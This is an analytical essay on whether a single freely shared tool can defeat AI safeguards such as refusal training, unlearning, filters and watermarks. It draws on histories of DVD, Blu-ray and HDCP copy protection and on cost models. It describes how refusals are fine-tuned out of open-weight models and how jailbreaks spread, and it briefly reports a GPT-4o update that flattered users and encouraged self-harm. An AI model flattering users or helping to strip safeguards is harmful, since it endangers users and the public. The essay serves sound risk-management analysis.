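# When one cheap open tool can defeat an AI safety measure across the whole industry

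## What does it mean for one tool to nullify a safety measure?

General-purpose AI models write text and code, generate images and sound, and answer questions on almost any subject. Some of these abilities could also help a person commit fraud or break into computers, and developers worry about more serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons. So they add safeguards that aim to stop misuse or trace it afterwards. Four common safeguards are training a model to refuse harmful requests, training dangerous knowledge out of it, running a separate program that blocks certain questions and answers, and hiding a mark in whatever the model generates. People have found ways around all four. How much a workaround matters depends largely on whether it stays with the person who found it or becomes a file that anyone can download.

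### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. The numbers that record the strength of each connection are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. The smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

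An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and training code. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's servers, which run the model and send back its answers. Some arrangements fall in between, such as when a developer lets customers adjust a closed model through its interface without giving them the weights.

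Open weights let researchers study a model from the inside, hospitals run it without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of small languages adapt it. But nobody can take a release back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

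The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because the network already has most of what it needs, and the new examples change its weights only slightly. Developers use fine-tuning to add safeguards, and others can use it to remove them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

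### The four kinds of measure

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour and reward it for answers that human raters approve of. Then they attack it with trick requests and train it on the ones that worked. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who copies the weights copies it too. They also copy the dangerous knowledge, because refusal training changes the model's answers but leaves its knowledge largely intact.

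Unlearning is training that aims to remove knowledge of a particular subject from a finished model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so that a user who gets past the refusals finds little of that knowledge. This change is also stored in the weights. The drawback is that the same knowledge often has good uses. A similar approach is to keep the material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with hazardous biosecurity texts for its gpt-oss models.

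An output filter is a separate program, often a second AI model, that checks what goes into or comes out of the main one and blocks some of it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer's setup in which one filter rejects harmful requests on arrival and another examines the request and answer together before the user sees anything. Both log what they catch, and users who repeatedly trigger them lose their accounts. All of this runs on the model operator's server. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, which may help honest businesses that want one, but Casper and colleagues say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable it.

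A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text, images or sound that a detector can find later. In text it is usually a slight bias in word choice, and in images a faint pattern across the pixels. It is meant to let a platform or an investigator tell that a machine made the content, and perhaps which machine, but it doesn't prevent anyone from generating content. The signal is in the content, where others can edit it. The step that inserts it usually runs on the developer's server, and Tse and colleagues point out that a person who runs an open-weight model at home can leave that step out. Some developers try to build the watermark into the model's weights, but this makes it vulnerable to fine-tuning.

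Who can switch off a safety measure depends on where it runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, made a similar distinction in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Filters, monitoring and account bans require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but someone who has them can often reverse it easily.

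### One user, one product, every product

In *Class Breaks* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier compares two door locks to show how software changes this sort of problem. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next, even of the same design. An electronic hotel lock may have a flaw that lets an attacker make a key card that opens every door. If the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can open the doors too. Schneier calls this a class break, a flaw that defeats a whole class of systems at once.

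How big the class is makes a great deal of difference, and with AI safeguards there are three sizes worth keeping apart.

The smallest failure is one user getting past a measure once, for example by rewording a request until a chatbot answers it. Such attacks, usually called jailbreaks, are common. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A jailbreak may stop working when the topic changes or when the developer next updates the model, and the next person may have to devise a new one.

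A larger failure occurs when one product's safety measure stops working for everybody. On a closed model, this requires what Clymer and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, a recipe that turns any forbidden question into a form the model will answer as fully as if it had no safeguards. Once the recipe is public, every user of that product can use it until the developer finds out and fixes the fault for all of them. On an open-weight model, one person can remove the refusals and upload the result, and everyone else can download the altered copy without needing a recipe. Thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are already in circulation, according to Casper and colleagues, and no developer can patch them.

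The largest failure is the measure failing in every product. A hotel chain with a broken lock can buy from another manufacturer, unless that manufacturer's locks have the same flaw. In AI, a measure could fail this widely if a tool defeated refusal training regardless of which developer did it, or if an unguarded model were good enough that misusers stopped bothering with guarded ones. A single clever attack has this effect only if several other conditions also hold.

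People tend to judge safeguards by the share of attacks they block, but that figure works best for the smallest kind of failure. Schneier makes the point with insurance. House fires strike a few homes each year, so an insurer can work with the average. An average is less useful for floods, which hit the whole town or nobody. Similarly, a filter that blocks 99 of 100 attempts looks strong if the hundredth attacker keeps the trick private, but much weaker if that attacker posts it. Unlike floods, attackers also search for weaknesses.

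### Weakened or nullified

Besides scale, it matters how much of the measure is left after an attack, which the word "broken" doesn't capture. Clymer and colleagues offer a better way to judge a safeguard, by the time it takes to get past it. Their hypothetical developer first estimates how likely a novice is to succeed at a harmful project after a given amount of work, and how much work novices would be willing to put in. (A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.) The developer makes this estimate for a world without the AI model and again for a world with the model and no safeguards. Then a team of hired attackers tries to get a list of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer uses the hours they need to adjust the second estimate. The remaining gap between the two estimates is the risk that the model adds with its safeguards in place.

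A tool nullifies a safety measure, in the sense that matters here, when it makes misuse about as quick and easy as it would be without the measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes a novice 300 hours unaided and 100 hours with an unguarded model. A safeguard that takes 250 hours to get past makes the model useless for the project, since the novice would finish sooner without it. If someone finds a trick that cuts the 250 hours to 50, the model saves the novice 150 hours, but 50 hours of tedious work with a fair chance of a ban will still put some people off. If a free program then cuts the 50 hours to ten minutes, the safeguard is no longer a meaningful obstacle.

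By this standard, most reports of "broken" safeguards describe weakening rather than nullification. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But it also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. The harder model's safeguards therefore gave some real protection, even though AISI's experts got past them.

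However, that figure counts only the effort of the first person to defeat the safeguard. With a tool, the second person's effort can be very different, depending on who runs the model. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that pays rewards for jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice could afford, and retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on whatever it finds. With luck, the jailbreak no longer works when the second person tries it. With an altered open-weight model, nobody can undo the change for everyone, so the second person only has to download it.

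A measure can also fail against determined people but still stop casual ones. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard. Taking a harmful model down from a hosting site is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, although a motivated one will find a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes serious computing power and expertise. How much it helps to stop only casual misusers depends on the harm. It prevents a good part of the damage if the worry is thousands of people making fake nude pictures of classmates, but it helps much less if one determined group could do something catastrophic. Even the protection against casual misuse is fragile, because it depends mostly on inconvenience,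 and a well-made tool makes removing a safeguard convenient.

### The same refusals in two places

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of harmful requests. Suppose a company offers the larger one through its website, while a private person downloads the same file. At first, both copies refuse the same requests. A visitor to the website can only type, so they have to find wording that gets past the refusals while the company monitors use, filters messages, bans users and updates the system. The person with the file can fine-tune the model in private to stop refusing, then post the result. OpenAI acknowledges that it could not then add protections or revoke access.

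The website's precautions now protect rather little, because a visitor whom the company turns away can download the weights instead. If the weights had never left the server, the precautions would have protected more, as long as no other freely available model could do the same job.

A model without refusals is only as dangerous as its abilities, so nullifying a safeguard is not necessarily a disaster. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful uses and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability in biology, chemistry and cyberattack. That conclusion applied to one model in August 2025, and open-weight models have become much more capable since.

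The question is which of the four kinds of measure still make misuse noticeably harder once anyone can download a cheap tool or small open model that undoes them. For those that do, it also matters which misusers they hinder, in how many products, and for how long.

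## Why did one program defeat DVD encryption for good, and did later copy protection do better?

Film studios faced free tools that defeated a whole industry's protection long before AI developers did. They sold millions of discs to people they did not trust, and the discs had to play on machines those people owned. Attackers broke the protection on discs, video cables and pay television, but the owners of these systems differed in how much they could repair afterwards.

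### How a DVD player unlocks a disc

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which dates from around 1996, encrypts the films on most commercial DVDs. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A company licensed to make DVD players receives a player key to build into its machine or program. A hidden area on each disc has room for 409 copies of another key, the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. The player uses its own key to decrypt one of these copies. It then uses the disc key to decrypt a title key, and the title key to decrypt the picture and sound.

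This arrangement let every licensed player play every studio's discs, including discs released years after the player was made. It also made a single player key very valuable to anyone who could extract it.

A standalone DVD player can keep its decryption key inside a chip, but a program on a home computer has to hold the key in memory, where the computer's owner can look for it. In September 1999, an anonymous programmer found barely hidden keys in Xing's software player. The Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous collaborators used the discovery to make DeCSS, a free Windows program that copied films off a DVD without the encryption, and released it on 6 October 1999. Johansen wrote the graphical interface but did not work out the decryption. A Norwegian appeals court later observed that the interface opened the program to people with no special knowledge of programming.

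### From one key to all of them

DeCSS could not open every film at first. The programmer Frank Stevenson began studying the cipher, or scrambling method, that October. In testimony recorded in *Transcript of Trial* (2000), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) put online, he recalled that only one player key was public when he joined the effort, and that it could not unlock every film. CSS had a defence against leaked keys, which cryptographers call revocation. Studios could leave the leaked key's copy of the disc key off new discs, so that the leaked key could not unlock them. This would have protected future films, though not the discs people already owned.

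Revocation was hardly usable in practice. The security firm ISE (2005) pointed out that CSS gave the same keys to every player of a given model. Revoking Xing's key would therefore have stopped every honest owner of the Xing player from watching new films.

The cipher was an even bigger problem. A CSS key is 40 bits long, which allows 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. When CSS came out, the United States did not let manufacturers export encryption with longer keys. A good home computer in 1999 could try every key within a day, and flaws in the cipher made a full search unnecessary. Someone with one player key could unlock a disc's key. The disc also held a copy of that key locked with each of the other player keys, so that person now had both the locked and unlocked versions for every other player. CSS was too weak to withstand a comparison of the two, and a few discs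 were enough to reveal the other player keys. *CSS key generation analysis* (1999), a message sent to a programmers' mailing list on 26 October 1999, explained how little work it took to get from one legitimate key to the next, and many more player keys followed.

Stevenson then removed the need for player keys. Each disc carries a check value that players use to confirm they have unlocked the disc key correctly. Stevenson found a way to recover the disc key from the check value in about 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) steps, which took less than 18 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. This made it possible to decrypt a film without knowing any player key, he told the U.S. District Court (2000) in New York, so the studios could not stop the method by revoking keys.

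CSS, the DVD encryption scheme, had two faults, and either was enough to defeat it. Its cipher was weak, and it put the secrets in the hands of the people it was meant to keep out. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, blamed the cipher and argued that the films would have been exposed even if every player had kept its key safe in hardware. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, also thought the cipher poor but argued that a much stronger one would not have saved the scheme. Nobody could correct either fault on discs already sold. Existing players could not have played new discs that used a different cipher, so the studios kept the old one. A US District Court ordered some defendants to stop posting the decryption program DeCSS (*Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, 2000), but by then programmers around the world were writing equivalents.

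### AACS could shut out a leaked key

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, came into use in 2006 and tested Schneier's view. Its designers replaced the weak cipher with AES, a public standard, and used 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values to try one by one. Customers' players still had to contain secrets, so the designers planned for leaks.

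Financial Cryptography's *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007) traces the method to three cryptographers, Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, and notes that satellite television has used the same general approach. The method broadcasts one message to a huge audience while excluding chosen members of it. It treats about two billion possible players as the leaves of a branching tree. Each player has a few hundred device keys, from which it can calculate billions of processing keys. A processing key belongs to a group of players, such as every player on one branch, or every player on that branch except one. The disc maker picks groups that together cover all the players that haven't been excluded, and puts a copy of the film's title key on the disc for each group. If one player's keys leak, the disc maker replaces its group with one that leaves that player out. The excluded player cannot calculate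 the new processing key, but the others on its branch can, so their owners notice nothing.

Revocation was therefore precise in theory, but it applied only to new discs. *AACS*, a series of blog posts from early 2007 by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), stressed that a revoked key still opens every older disc it could open before.

The authority that runs AACS also has to find out which player's device keys were stolen. Suppose an attacker keeps the keys secret and runs a website that unlocks discs on request. The authority can send the site a fake disc header that only half of all players could unlock. Whether or not the site unlocks it, the result rules out half of the possible players. In the simplest case, about 31 such tests would identify one player out of two billion. Readers of the Princeton blog soon suggested ways for the site to frustrate these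 tests, such as answering only requests that matched discs on sale.

### The breaks of 2006 and 2007

In December 2006, an anonymous programmer called muslix64 released BackupHDDVD, a free program that decrypted HD DVD films once the user supplied the right key. It came without keys, but within weeks other people were extracting them from the memory of software players and posting them online. They could do this without breaking the AES encryption because the players, like Xing's DVD player in 1999, stored keys where the computer's owner could find them.

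The first keys people posted each worked for only one film, so someone with technical skill had to get hold of every new disc. In February 2007, a forum member, Arnezami, published a processing key that opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. Princeton CITP attributed this to a quirk in how the AACS authority had chosen its keys. All the discs used the same 512 processing keys, and each player could calculate exactly one of them. According to Princeton CITP, the authority could easily have used different sets on different discs, so that one leaked key would have opened far fewer. The discs that the Princeton researchers examined also did not use the main tracing feature. AACS was much better designed than CSS, but the authority lost part of that advantage through the way it ran the system in the first year.

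Repair was slow. The authority's contract gave player makers 90 days' notice before it revoked their keys, so they could prepare updates. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains that the authority was cautious because revoking the affected programs outright would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing discs. In April, the makers of the compromised software players issued new versions, and the first discs that shut out the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May.

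SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, could already decrypt the new discs five days before that date. It had extracted a key from another player and kept it secret. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft waited until the authority had revoked all the publicly known keys before using its own. The authority could identify and revoke the new key too, but only after another 90 days. Even if the contract allowed a shorter wait, making and shipping discs would take several weeks. Attackers could extract several keys in advance and release them one at a time.

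Later results were more mixed. A new version of the keys in April 2008 lasted five days, and one that August was broken the day it was released. Two versions from that autumn lasted about six months before anyone publicly broke them. The authority was still issuing new versions in 2022.

AACS did better than CSS, though it did not stop copying. Anyone with DeCSS or one of its successors could open any DVD without ever needing an update, whereas copying new Blu-ray discs depended on somebody continuing to extract keys. One reader commenting on Princeton CITP's post thought AACS could achieve nothing more than this, and that it was rather futile if attackers could keep up. That seems a little harsh, because studios earn much of a disc's revenue soon after its release, so even a few weeks of protection can be worth having.

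Revocation could also make matters worse. Princeton CITP imagined an attacker who has secretly extracted one player's device keys and releases title keys for a few films each week. If the authority revokes the device keys, the attacker no longer has any reason to keep them secret and publishes them, which unlocks every older disc at once. The authority may therefore do better to tolerate the leaks, since most older films then stay protected, and a clever attacker will release title keys just slowly enough that revocation isn't worthwhile. A reader objected that old films matter much less to studios than new ones, which would favour revocation. The dilemma hardly arose in the spring of 2007 because the important keys were already public.

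### A master key that revocation could not repair

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the video signal on the cable between a player and a television and checks that the receiving device has a licence. It too had a revocation list, but someone who obtained the central authority's master key could make the list useless.

Each HDCP device has a public key, a string of twenty ones and twenty zeros, and a private key of 40 secret numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys. Each then adds up the twenty of its own secret numbers that are in the same positions as the ones in the other's public key. The two totals always match because the authority calculates every private key from one master secret, a 40-by-40 grid of numbers, by adding together the rows that correspond to the ones in the device's public key. The devices use the shared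 total to encrypt the signal.

Because the scheme uses only addition, each pair of public and private keys reveals a little of the grid. In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that anyone with 40 sufficiently different pairs could work out the master secret by solving simultaneous equations. An ordinary desktop computer could do it in seconds. In their simulations, 40 random pairs were sufficiently different about 30% of the time, and 50 random pairs almost always included a set that worked. Licensed manufacturers could buy 10,000 pairs for $16,000, far more than they needed to recover the master secret. The designers had wanted a system that fitted on a very small, cheap circuit, and had invented their own method instead of using a standard one.

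Nine years later, in September 2010, somebody posted the master key online. Intel confirmed on 16 September that it was genuine, and Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* reported that the company was investigating how anyone could have obtained it. In *The Master Key*, a talk at a hacker congress in Germany, segher and Wanda (2024) said that they and a colleague had derived the key themselves, though people still speak of a leak. They had found seven to nine key pairs in firmware updates, then got the rest from about 45 graphics cards that the colleague had bought from an online shop. The total of a little over 50 pairs fits the 2001 simulations well. They later returned the cards at a small profit, because the shop refunded the current price, which had gone up.

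Revocation could not help, because anyone with the master key can generate new private keys that are not on any revocation list. Crosby and colleagues had predicted this too. The authority had to replace the system, and several devices were using version 2 of HDCP by 2012. *Reposted* (2012), a blog post, described new flaws in version 2.1, and the authority revised the specification again. These changes did not fix the televisions and players that people already owned.

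Yet breaking HDCP completely changed little for most people. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an assessment that using the key would require custom hardware, so the likely result was black-market devices rather than a program like DeCSS. People who wanted to copy films could also decrypt the disc directly, so they had less reason to capture the video from the cable. The attack on HDCP was more thorough cryptanalysis than the first version of DeCSS, which had only one player key, but DeCSS was a free program that ran on computers people already had.

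### Pay television

Pay television companies were in a stronger position than the studios because they were selling a continuing service. Many satellite operators put the decryption secrets on a removable smart card in the receiver. When pirates learned to copy or alter a card, the operator could post new cards to its subscribers and then stop sending signals that the old ones could unlock. Replacing millions of cards was too expensive to do often, but it cut off the pirates' existing cards along with the old official ones, which studios could not do with DVDs they had already sold.

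Operators also limited how useful a stolen key was. A satellite broadcast goes out to perhaps millions of homes under one shared key, but the operator changes that key every few seconds, so a pirate has to get each new key to other viewers almost immediately. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Peter Biddle and three colleagues at Microsoft, warned that fast networks could make such sharing practical. Pirates could also record the encrypted broadcast and apply the keys later. The paper noted that an operator's losses grow with the number of customers who share a key. Cable companies were safer than satellite companies because they could more cheaply send different signals to smaller groups.

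These measures protected only the subscription. A paying customer could still record a film from the screen with a video-capture card, which cost about $100 at the time, and share the recording with anyone.

### Why one expert is enough

Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" to mean any network through which people share copied files, from friends swapping discs to internet file-sharing services. They assumed that some fraction of users will always manage to get any widely sold work into a form they can copy, that people will copy things if they can and if the things interest them, and that fast connections link people to one another.

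If these assumptions hold, it hardly matters how hard the protection is for an average customer to break. Suppose that one user in a million can remove the encryption from a film. Without a network, only that user and a few friends have free copies, and everyone else must break the encryption themselves. An efficient network lets them find and download the expert's copy instead. Each person who downloads it can also pass it on, so it stays available even if the expert disappears.

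The same applies to the tools. Biddle and colleagues used the phrase "break once, break everywhere" for systems open to a class break, like Schneier's hotel locks. CSS was their prime example, and most commercial systems of the time had the same weakness. In a strong system, someone who broke one player would learn nothing useful about breaking the next. That stops a tool from spreading, but one broken player is still enough to extract a film, which then circulates without any protection.

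They concluded that the efficiency of the network could matter more than the details of the protection. Even a weak system like CSS would work well if people could share files only within small, isolated groups, but sophisticated protection would be useless if they could instantly send files to everyone who wanted them. Conditions in 2002 lay in between. Music files were small and easy to share, but downloading a film took so long that renting it for a few dollars was often the better deal. As connections improved, inconvenience would protect films less.

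"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" advised businesses to compete with the darknet on price and convenience, since stronger protection made the legal product worse than the free one. This advice was largely right for music, and by 2009 Apple's iTunes store was selling songs without copy protection. Film studios did not follow, and Blu-ray discs still carry AACS encryption.

### What carries over to AI

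The comparison works best for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a published model, just as a studio cannot recall its discs. A model with its refusals removed is also worth more than a copied film, because it will keep answering new questions for as long as anyone runs it.

A closed model is more like pay television, because its safeguards have to prevent repeated use of a capability, while a film needs to leak only once. A user who tricks the model into one harmful answer must get past the safeguards again for the next one. In the meantime, the developer can repair the safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting 90 days for player makers or sending out cards. The customer also holds nothing secret, whereas every DVD player contained the keys.

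Some model outputs can be copied and shared like films, though. If one user gets a model to write a finished piece of attack software, that user can post it and nobody else needs the model. Answers other people got are much less useful to someone who needs help over weeks with a project that keeps going wrong. The darknet argument therefore applies more strongly to a closed model when the misuse needs one good answer than when it needs a continuing supply of them.

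The DVD industry had also agreed on a single system. Every studio's discs had to work in every maker's player, so breaking CSS defeated the whole industry's protection. AI developers don't need that kind of compatibility, so they have no common standard that would give all their safeguards the same weakness, though the safeguards may still share one for other reasons.

The people who made the tools often had ordinary motives. Stevenson said his work helped programmers who wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. BackupHDDVD's developer was annoyed that software players cut picture quality or would not play films on computers without HDCP equipment. Pirates then used tools that other people had built for convenience. This matters for AI because very few people want help with a serious attack, but many dislike a chatbot that refuses harmless requests.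 If those users build and share a tool that removes refusals, the few who want help with an attack can download it too.

Finally, copy protection could still be useful to the companies behind it after it stopped preventing copying. To make a licensed DVD player, a manufacturer had to accept the industry's conditions, including region codes, which let a disc play only in certain parts of the world. Those conditions still bound established manufacturers after DeCSS. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* expected mainstream manufacturers to keep taking HDCP licences after 2010, and described the system as mainly "a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". DVDs themselves sold extremely well after anyone could copy them, because enough people still paid. The long life of CSS is therefore little evidence that it stopped copying. Similarly, the continued use of refusals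 in open-weight models is little evidence that they prevent misuse, because a developer may keep training them in for business customers who want a well-behaved chatbot.

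## What has to be true for one tool to defeat every product?

DeCSS worked on every studio's discs because several conditions held at once. Customers owned the players, all the discs used one encryption system, the program needed no expertise, and nobody could change a disc after selling it. Whether one tool can defeat an AI safety measure everywhere also depends on a combination of conditions, which six questions can test:

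1. Is the part that enforces the measure in the user's hands?
2. Do different products share a design or a secret?
3. Can unskilled people reuse the break?
4. Can the maker repair copies already in use?
5. Is there a substitute, meaning another model that lacks the safeguard and is good enough for the same misuse?
6. Does the harm need one success or many?

No single author poses all six. The list combines Schneier's class breaks, the darknet argument of Biddle and colleagues, law professor Peter Swire's analysis of secrecy in defence (*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, 2001), and economic research on goods that a whole community shares.

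### How a break spreads

A check that runs on the user's own machine is the easiest to defeat. Biddle and colleagues considered proposals to make home computers check films and music for watermarks. They thought a software detector would be almost useless, because the owner could replace the program that contained it.

The user of an open-weight model controls all of it, including its refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore set the demanding standard that any safeguard in published weights must survive fine-tuning by someone trying to remove it. They also describe early proposals to encrypt the weights and keep the key in the graphics chip that runs the model, so that nobody could run or modify the model without authorisation. This would put some of the enforcement outside the user's control, but nobody has demonstrated it on a leading model. Storing a key in a chip also doesn't put it out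 of reach, since the people who rebuilt the HDCP master key got most of the keys they used from ordinary graphics cards.

If products share a secret, such as a master key, one leak can open all of them immediately. AI developers don't share a secret like this, but they do use similar methods and sometimes leave out the same safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), which compares AI companies, lists open-weight models from both OpenAI and Google as having no tamper-resistant safeguards. A way of removing refusals from one company's model has a fair chance of working on the other's, perhaps after some adjustment. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers could study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models, whose developers' controls and monitoring make the flaws harder to find directly.

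A way to defeat a safety measure spreads further when it takes no skill to reuse. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), removing the guardrails from open-weight models used to take time and deep expertise, but within months it became far more accessible and popular.

Repairing a defense can make what attackers have learned about it useless. Swire imagines protecting a house with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but once someone posts its location online, everyone else walks around it. The owner can then fill in the pit and dig another somewhere else. A company can keep changing the defenses of a closed model in this way, but not those of a model whose weights it has published.

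Swire also points out that a hidden camera stays useful longer than a pit, because intruders can walk past without noticing it. Similarly, an attacker can learn much more from a filter that visibly blocks a request than from quiet monitoring of accounts.

### What each user pays

A simple cost model shows why sharing matters so much. Let F be the one-time cost of finding a way around a safeguard and turning it into something other people can use. N is the number of people who share the result, and m is the cost that each of them still pays per use. On an open-weight model, m is mostly the cost of running it. On a closed model, m includes the company's fees, the time spent rewording requests, and the trouble of replacing banned accounts. For a single use, the average cost per person is

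F/N + m

Suppose F is $4,400. Someone who works alone and keeps the result private pays $4,400 plus m. If a thousand people share the result, each person's part of F is $4.40. The table adds an invented m of $20 and also shows what happens if the developer makes the safeguard ten times as expensive to break.

| People sharing the break (N) | Each person's part of F | Total with m = $20 | Total if F were $44,000 |
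|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,400 | $4,420 | $44,020 |
| 10 | $440 | $460 | $4,420 |
| 1,000 | $4.40 | $24.40 | $64 |
| 100,000 | $0.04 | $20.04 | $20.44 |

The tenfold increase in F is a serious obstacle to someone working alone, but it adds only 40 cents each when 100,000 people share it. Sharing the tool does not reduce m, so if a developer can raise m from $20 to $60, everyone pays the extra $40 on every use. A tool nullifies a safeguard when F/N + m is close to the cost of using a model that never had the safeguard.

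Several of the six tests affect N. N is larger when many products share a design or when the tool takes no skill to use. Repair makes N smaller, because only people who use the tool before the fix can share the tool's cost. If a developer fixes the fault after 20 people have used the tool, each person's share of the $4,400 is $220, and the next group needs a new break. Control of the server mainly affects m, since the company can monitor, slow down and ban users.

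F/N is only an average. Usually one person or a small group bears all of F, and everyone else gets the tool free. If F is very high, there could be nobody willing to build the tool. But, as with the DVD tools, the person who builds it may be willing to work unpaid and may have no wish to misuse anything.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes a similar distinction about online crime. Some attacks take almost the same effort however many people they target, while others take effort for each victim, and the first kind reaches vastly more people. The paper counts victims and N counts misusers, but in both cases the effort repeated for each person limits the number.

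The protection m gives depends on how many uses the harm requires. Suppose filters and bans on a closed model bring m to $30 per answer, while an altered open-weight model costs ten cents per answer to run. A misuser who needs one answer will hardly notice the difference. For a project that needs 200, the answers would cost $6,000 on the closed model and $20 on the open one.

Sharing the tool matters much less if a single group could cause a catastrophe. That is possible, and any group with some money could afford the $4,400.

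### The least protected product

These sums cover a single product, but misusers can choose between products. A well-informed misuser will pick the cheapest one that is capable enough, so their cost is the smallest value of F/N + m among the products that can do the job.

Suppose three models can all give the same harmful help, and getting it costs $10,000 from the first, $500 from the second and $60 from the third. The average is $3,520, but the misuser pays $60. If the first company makes its model ten times as expensive to misuse, the average rises to $33,520 and the misuser still pays $60. The first company's work would matter only if the two cheaper models could not do the job. Such capability gaps exist but may not last long. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyberattack skills.

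Car theft offers some evidence that offenders do switch in this way. British manufacturers started fitting steering locks, which stop anyone steering the car without its key, to new cars in 1970 and 1971. *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (Mayhew, Clarke and Hough, 1980) compared samples of London thefts and found that new cars made up 20.9% of the cars stolen in 1969 but only 5.1% in 1973. Yet *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that national vehicle thefts rose by 42% over the same period, and the risk to older cars without locks nearly doubled. Thieves had apparently moved to the older cars, which were good enough for someone who wanted a ride home. Mayhew and colleagues suggested that owners would get the full benefit only if every car had a lock at the same time.

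West Germany came closer to doing that. Its law covered new vehicles from July 1961 and almost all cars and motorcycles on the road a year later. Vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20% lower than in 1960. The comparison with Britain is imperfect because British thefts might have risen anyway. German thefts were back at their old level by 1970, but there were many more vehicles by then, and Webb found that thefts per vehicle fell for six years after the law took effect.

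AI safeguards are at least as uneven as car locks were. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, so people blocked by one model's safeguards could try another model.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied this as a public goods problem. A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it, which tempts people to free ride, or leave the work to others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the amount, as when each person looks after one link of a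 chain. Under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines it, as when the whole community needs only one prize and anyone's effort might win it.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, applies these rules to computer systems. If two people put in efforts x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, the system's reliability may depend on x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, on the smaller of the two, or on the larger. Varian illustrates the rules with city walls. Everyone's work may add to the strength of a single wall, an enemy may cross wherever the wall is lowest, or there may be several walls of which only the highest matters.

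In Varian's model, each person receives a value v if the system works and bears a cost c for each unit of effort. People add effort until the extra chance of success is no longer worth the cost. In the weakest-link case, doing more than the other person achieves nothing, so nobody does. Reliability therefore depends on whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. When costs vary, a larger group tends to be less reliable because it is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort.

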